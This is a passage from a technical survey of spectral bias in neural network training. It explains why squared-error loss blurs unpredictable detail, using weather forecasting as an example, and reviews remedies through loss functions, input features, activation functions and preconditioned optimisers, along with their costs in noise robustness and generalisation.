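The study covers one equation in one dimension. The learning rate also fell to 1% of its starting value during each run, which may have caused some of the levelling off but would not explain why the remaining error was flat.

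### Detail that the inputs do not determine

Suppose that several targets are possible for the same input, and let $m$ be their average, the conditional mean. By Parseval's theorem the expected squared error is a sum over frequencies, and each term splits in two:

$$E|\hat h_k-\hat f_k|^2 = |\hat h_k-\hat m_k|^2 + E|\hat f_k-\hat m_k|^2.$$

The cross term is zero because $\hat f_k-\hat m_k$ averages to zero. The last term does not depend on the output, so the error is lowest when $\hat h_k = \hat m_k$. The target's average power is $|\hat m_k|^2 + E|\hat f_k-\hat m_k|^2$. The best prediction lacks the second term, which is the power of the part of the target that the input does not determine.

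For a numerical case, take the three-wave curve and shift it sideways by an unknown distance $s$:

$$f(x) = \sin(x+s)+\sin(3(x+s))+\sin(5(x+s)).$$

If $s$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, averaging over the shifts multiplies the wave of frequency $k$ by $e^{-0.045k^2}$. The table compares this average with a sharp guess that sets $s = 0$ and keeps every wave at full height. Leaving a wave out gives an error of 1.

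| Frequency | Height in the best prediction | Squared error of the best prediction | Squared error of the sharp guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.89 | 1.35 |

The shift is the same for all three waves, but it is a larger fraction of a shorter wave's cycle. At frequency 5, the sharp guess has a larger error than predicting no wave. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, because a storm forecast in the wrong place adds error both where the storm occurs and where it was forecast.

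This argument doesn't depend on the network or the optimiser. Even a model with no spectral bias would blur the curve if it reached the lowest expected squared error.

### Blurred weather forecasts

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, found this blurring in GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather. While training a coarse version of the model, they tracked the amplitude ratio and the coherence for temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km. After a rapid adjustment at the start, the two stayed close. The model first smoothed these patterns away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the smoothing increased at longer lead times.

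This is the pattern in the table for unpredictable detail. The coherence rose only gradually, so slow learning also contributed. The matching numbers show that, at each stage, the model smoothed by about the amount that minimises squared error at its current skill.

Their remedy changes the loss. Let $P_h$ and $P_f$ be the power of the forecast and of the true weather at one scale. The squared error at that scale is

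$$\left(\sqrt{P_h}-\sqrt{P_f}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_hP_f}\,(1-C).$$

The first term compares amplitudes, and the second penalizes imperfect coherence. A forecast can reduce the second term by losing power. Subich and colleagues prevent this by replacing $\sqrt{P_hP_f}$ in that term with the larger of $P_h$ and $P_f$. A forecast with less than the true power then no longer reduces the second term, so the loss is lowest at the true amplitude, whatever the coherence.

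Training GraphCast further on this loss improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. Effective resolution is roughly the finest scale at which a model's forecasts have realistic variability. The training also improved predictions of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. It took about 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train similar models from scratch.

The restored detail has a realistic strength but may still be in the wrong place. If the coherence $C$ stays the same, restoring full amplitude raises the relative squared error from $1-C^2$ to $2-2C$, an increase of $(1-C)^2$. At a coherence of 0.6, the error rises from 0.64 to 0.80. This may be worthwhile when realistic storm strengths matter more than the smallest average error at each location.

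### Matching power without matching phase

Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, keep squared error and add a penalty on the spectrum. They group nearby frequencies into $N$ bins and compare the average power $P_h(i)$ of the output in bin $i$ with the target's power $P_f(i)$:

$$L = \text{MSE} + \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{P_h(i)+\epsilon}{P_f(i)+\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

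Because the penalty uses ratios, a weak bin counts as much as a strong one. The small constant $\epsilon$ reduces the influence of bins with almost no power. The penalty ignores phase, so the squared-error term has to position the waves correctly.

They tested a one-dimensional version, without bins, on a sum of ten waves like the one Rahaman and colleagues used. After 60,000 training steps, the six-layer ReLU network had a mean squared error of 0.202 when trained on squared error alone and 0.018 with the penalty added at weight $\mu = 5$. The benefit depended on the weight, with an error of 0.206 at $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.081 at $\mu = 10$. This target is fully predictable, so the penalty helped here by speeding up slow learning.

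The results for chaotic systems, where prediction eventually fails, are different. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem for chaos, the choice of $\epsilon$ traded forecast accuracy against the spectrum:

| Loss | Forecast error | Relative error of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.211 | 2,283 |
| With penalty, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | 0.131 | 1,081 |
| With penalty, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.163 | 0.36 |

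The forecast errors varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 0.1, so their ranking is uncertain. The improvement in the spectrum is much clearer. A relative error in the thousands cannot come from missing detail, because losing all the power at a frequency gives a relative error of only 1. The output of the network trained on squared error must therefore have had far too much power at some frequencies, which looks more like an error floor than blurring.

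In a test on two-dimensional turbulence, the penalty kept the flow stable and its spectrum realistic over 900 forecast steps, but it did not significantly improve the correlation with the true flow. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that statistical measures matter more for such systems, which is reasonable because nobody could predict the exact flow that far ahead.

### Giving high frequencies more weight

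If the problem is slow learning, the remedy has to raise the learning rates of high frequencies relative to those of low ones. The most direct way is to weight the squared error. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend use a Sobolev norm, which weights each frequency by a power of $1+k$:

$$L_s = \tfrac12\sum_k(1+k)^{2s}|\hat r_k|^2.$$

Apart from errors due to finite width and uneven sampling, the learning rate at frequency $k$ changes from $\lambda_k$ to $(1+k)^{2s}\lambda_k$, so learning at high frequencies is faster when $s$ is positive and slower when it is negative.

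On a circle, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network fall as $k^{-2}$ when $k$ is large, so $s = 1$ should roughly balance the convergence rates. But the lowest frequencies have larger eigenvalues than this rule would give. With the exact eigenvalues for a network with biases, frequency 1 converges 181 times as fast as frequency 9 at $s = 0$ and still 7 times as fast at $s = 1$. At $s = 2$, frequency 9 converges 3.5 times as fast as frequency 1, but frequency 3 is still slower than frequency 1.

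The experimental results fit these numbers well. Yu, Yang and Townsend trained a wide ReLU network for 5,000 epochs on a sum of nine waves, using values of $s$ from −1 to 4. The order of learning reversed completely once $s$ was above 2. On an ordinary sphere, with degrees up to 30, the order was reversed at $s = 2.5$.

The Fourier coefficients of a ReLU network fall only as $k^{-2}$, so the full sum is infinite for $s\ge 3/2$ unless the network is a straight-line function. The sum then has to stop at some maximum frequency.

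The weighting does not restore unpredictable detail. It multiplies both parts of the expected error at frequency $k$ by the same number, so the minimum stays at the conditional mean.

Losses that contain derivatives apply a similar weighting automatically. Physics-informed networks, for example, train on how badly the output violates a differential equation. Differentiating twice multiplies a wave by $k^2$, so squaring the violation weights its error by $k^4$. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, trained the same network on three losses, with

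$$u(x) = \cos(\pi x)+\tfrac12\cos(6\pi x)+\tfrac12\cos(36\pi x)$$

as the solution of a Poisson equation. Under ordinary squared error, the relative errors at frequencies 1 and 6 fell before the error at 36. Under an energy loss with first derivatives, which gives a weight of $k^2$, the error at 36 fell about as fast as the others. Under the physics-informed loss it fell first, and the error at frequency 1 was still large after 3,000 epochs. Over-correcting therefore produces a new problem at the low frequencies.

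In their 2025 review, Xu and colleagues say that physics-informed networks generally still learn low frequencies first, and that high-order derivatives can make training unstable. This is compatible with Feng's comparison, because the order in which a network learns frequencies depends on the product of the loss weight and the kernel's eigenvalue. Feng's network had sinusoidal inputs, which make the eigenvalues fall less steeply with frequency.

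### Changing the inputs or the activation function

Sinusoidal input features are an older remedy that Tancik and colleagues popularised in 2020. Instead of the coordinate $x$, the network receives many waves $\cos(\omega_jx+b_j)$ with fixed frequencies $\omega_j$, usually drawn at random. A function that varies rapidly with $x$ can vary slowly with these inputs.

If the ReLU network on a circle takes $\cos5\theta$ and $\sin5\theta$ as inputs instead of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the target $\sin5\theta$ becomes a wave of frequency 1 relative to its inputs. With bias terms, the network learns it about 56 times as fast. But this network can produce only frequencies that are multiples of 5, so practical versions use a wide range of input frequencies.

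The features do not remove spectral bias entirely. In Feng's comparison, the network with these features still learned frequency 36 last under squared error. Feng's design adds an attention mechanism that chooses which features to emphasise at each position, and it learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks with the same features. Frequencies that are too high can also cause aliasing.

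Another option is to change the activation function. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues propose the hat function, a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Like Macià and Nakamura, they analyze training with the biases fixed and only the heights of the units trained, so the learning rates for ReLU units again fall as the fourth power of frequency. With evenly spaced, suitably scaled hats, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates stays below a fixed bound, however wide the network is.

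The difference comes from how the units overlap. A ReLU changes the output everywhere to the right of its corner, so building a fast wave takes many large heights that nearly cancel. A hat overlaps only its neighbours. Away from the ends of the interval, the rates for hats are proportional to

$$\frac23+\frac13\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the change of phase from one hat to the next. The fastest rate is therefore only three times the slowest.

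Hong and colleagues tested deep networks on ten waves of equal height. A hat network reached a training loss of about $10^{-22}$ after 800 epochs, while a ReLU network was at about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000. The activation function may not explain all of this difference, because the networks also had different initial weights and learning rates. The hat networks started with larger weights, and in Xu and colleagues' tanh experiments, larger initial weights were enough to disturb the usual order of learning low frequencies before high ones.

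In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean gets a similar effect by multiplying each ReLU unit by a local triangular weight. For squared-error regression, this cut the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 in models of the same size. The advantage persisted when the hidden layer was trained too. With a loss based on first derivatives, however, the same design made the model learn high frequencies first. To address this, Dolean also changes the optimiser.

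### Changing the optimiser

Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026) compared architectures, activation functions, losses and optimisers, and found that spectral bias depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture. Their paper, *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning*, gives guidelines for reducing the bias in scientific applications.

The kernel calculation shows why. A preconditioned optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges the steps in directions where the output responds weakly. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The Levenberg–Marquardt method takes the step

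$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,(\mu I+J^TJ)^{-1}J^Tr,$$

where $\mu$ is a damping constant. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that this changes each learning rate from $\lambda$ to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

With rates of 1, 1/9 and 1/25 for frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and $\mu = 1/25$, the new rates are 0.96, 0.74 and 0.50. Frequency 1 is now learned about twice as fast as frequency 5, instead of 25 times as fast. Removing the damping gives the Gauss–Newton method, in which every pattern decays at the same rate except those with eigenvalues below a numerical cutoff, which the method does not learn.

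Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a small network on 100 sample points from a sum of three sine waves. Under Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies decayed at nearly the same exponential rate. Levenberg–Marquardt fell between Gauss–Newton and gradient descent, depending on the damping. The advantage faded later in training, when the kernel had changed. Each step also takes a lot of computation because it involves solving a large system of equations.

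Preconditioning might also help with an error floor, because it speeds up every slow pattern, whether or not the pattern is a wave. Adam is a simple preconditioner that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, here $10^{-8}$. By the end of the Poisson runs, the gradients had shrunk below that constant for at least 93.5% of the parameters in the GELU network and the nonlinear FNO. Adam was then scaling nearly all the gradients by about the same factor, much as plain gradient descent does. A smaller constant would be easy to try.

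Another way to lower the error floor is to train a second network on the residual of the first, then a third on what remains. Ainslie and colleagues credit Wang and Lai with using this method to get past plateaus near $10^{-5}$. When the target's spectrum falls steeply, capturing higher frequencies requires a much lower floor. With smooth forcing, for example, doubling the range of accurate frequencies requires an error 16 times smaller.

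### The price in noise and generalisation

Slow learning of high frequencies protects a network from high-frequency noise, so removing spectral bias removes that protection. Suppose the target's wave at frequency $k$ has height $1/k^2$ and noise in the labels adds an error of height 0.02 at every frequency. Fitting frequency $k$ completely then replaces a squared error proportional to $k^{-4}$ with one proportional to 0.0004. This reduces the error only up to $k = 7$, so learning higher frequencies faster makes the output worse.

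Hong and colleagues measured this loss of protection. They added waves of frequency 2 to 5 as noise to a slowly varying two-dimensional target and tracked the error against the clean target. For ReLU networks, the error dipped before the network fitted the higher-frequency noise, so stopping early would have helped. For hat networks, the error curves looked much the same at every noise frequency.

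Yu, Yang and Townsend saw the same trade-off in a network that removes noise from images of digits, where the Sobolev weights applied to frequencies across the output image. Negative values of $s$ generally worked better when the noise was at high frequencies, and positive values helped when it was at low frequencies. They advise choosing $s$ from theory or by testing on held-out data.

Preconditioned optimisers can also generalise worse for reasons unrelated to noise. Jiang and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with cross-entropy loss. A Gauss–Newton method improved accuracy on unseen sums sooner than Adam, but stalled at 45%, while Adam reached 100%. Switching from Gauss–Newton to Adam partway through training brought accuracy to 100%. On MNIST, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a variant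 of Adam, also closed the generalisation gap.

They suggest that the preconditioned methods keep the network close to its initial kernel, while Adam lets it develop new features. The recovery after switching supports this, since learning high frequencies early evidently did no permanent damage. Their results favour starting with a preconditioned method and finishing with Adam, the reverse of the usual order when networks solve differential equations.
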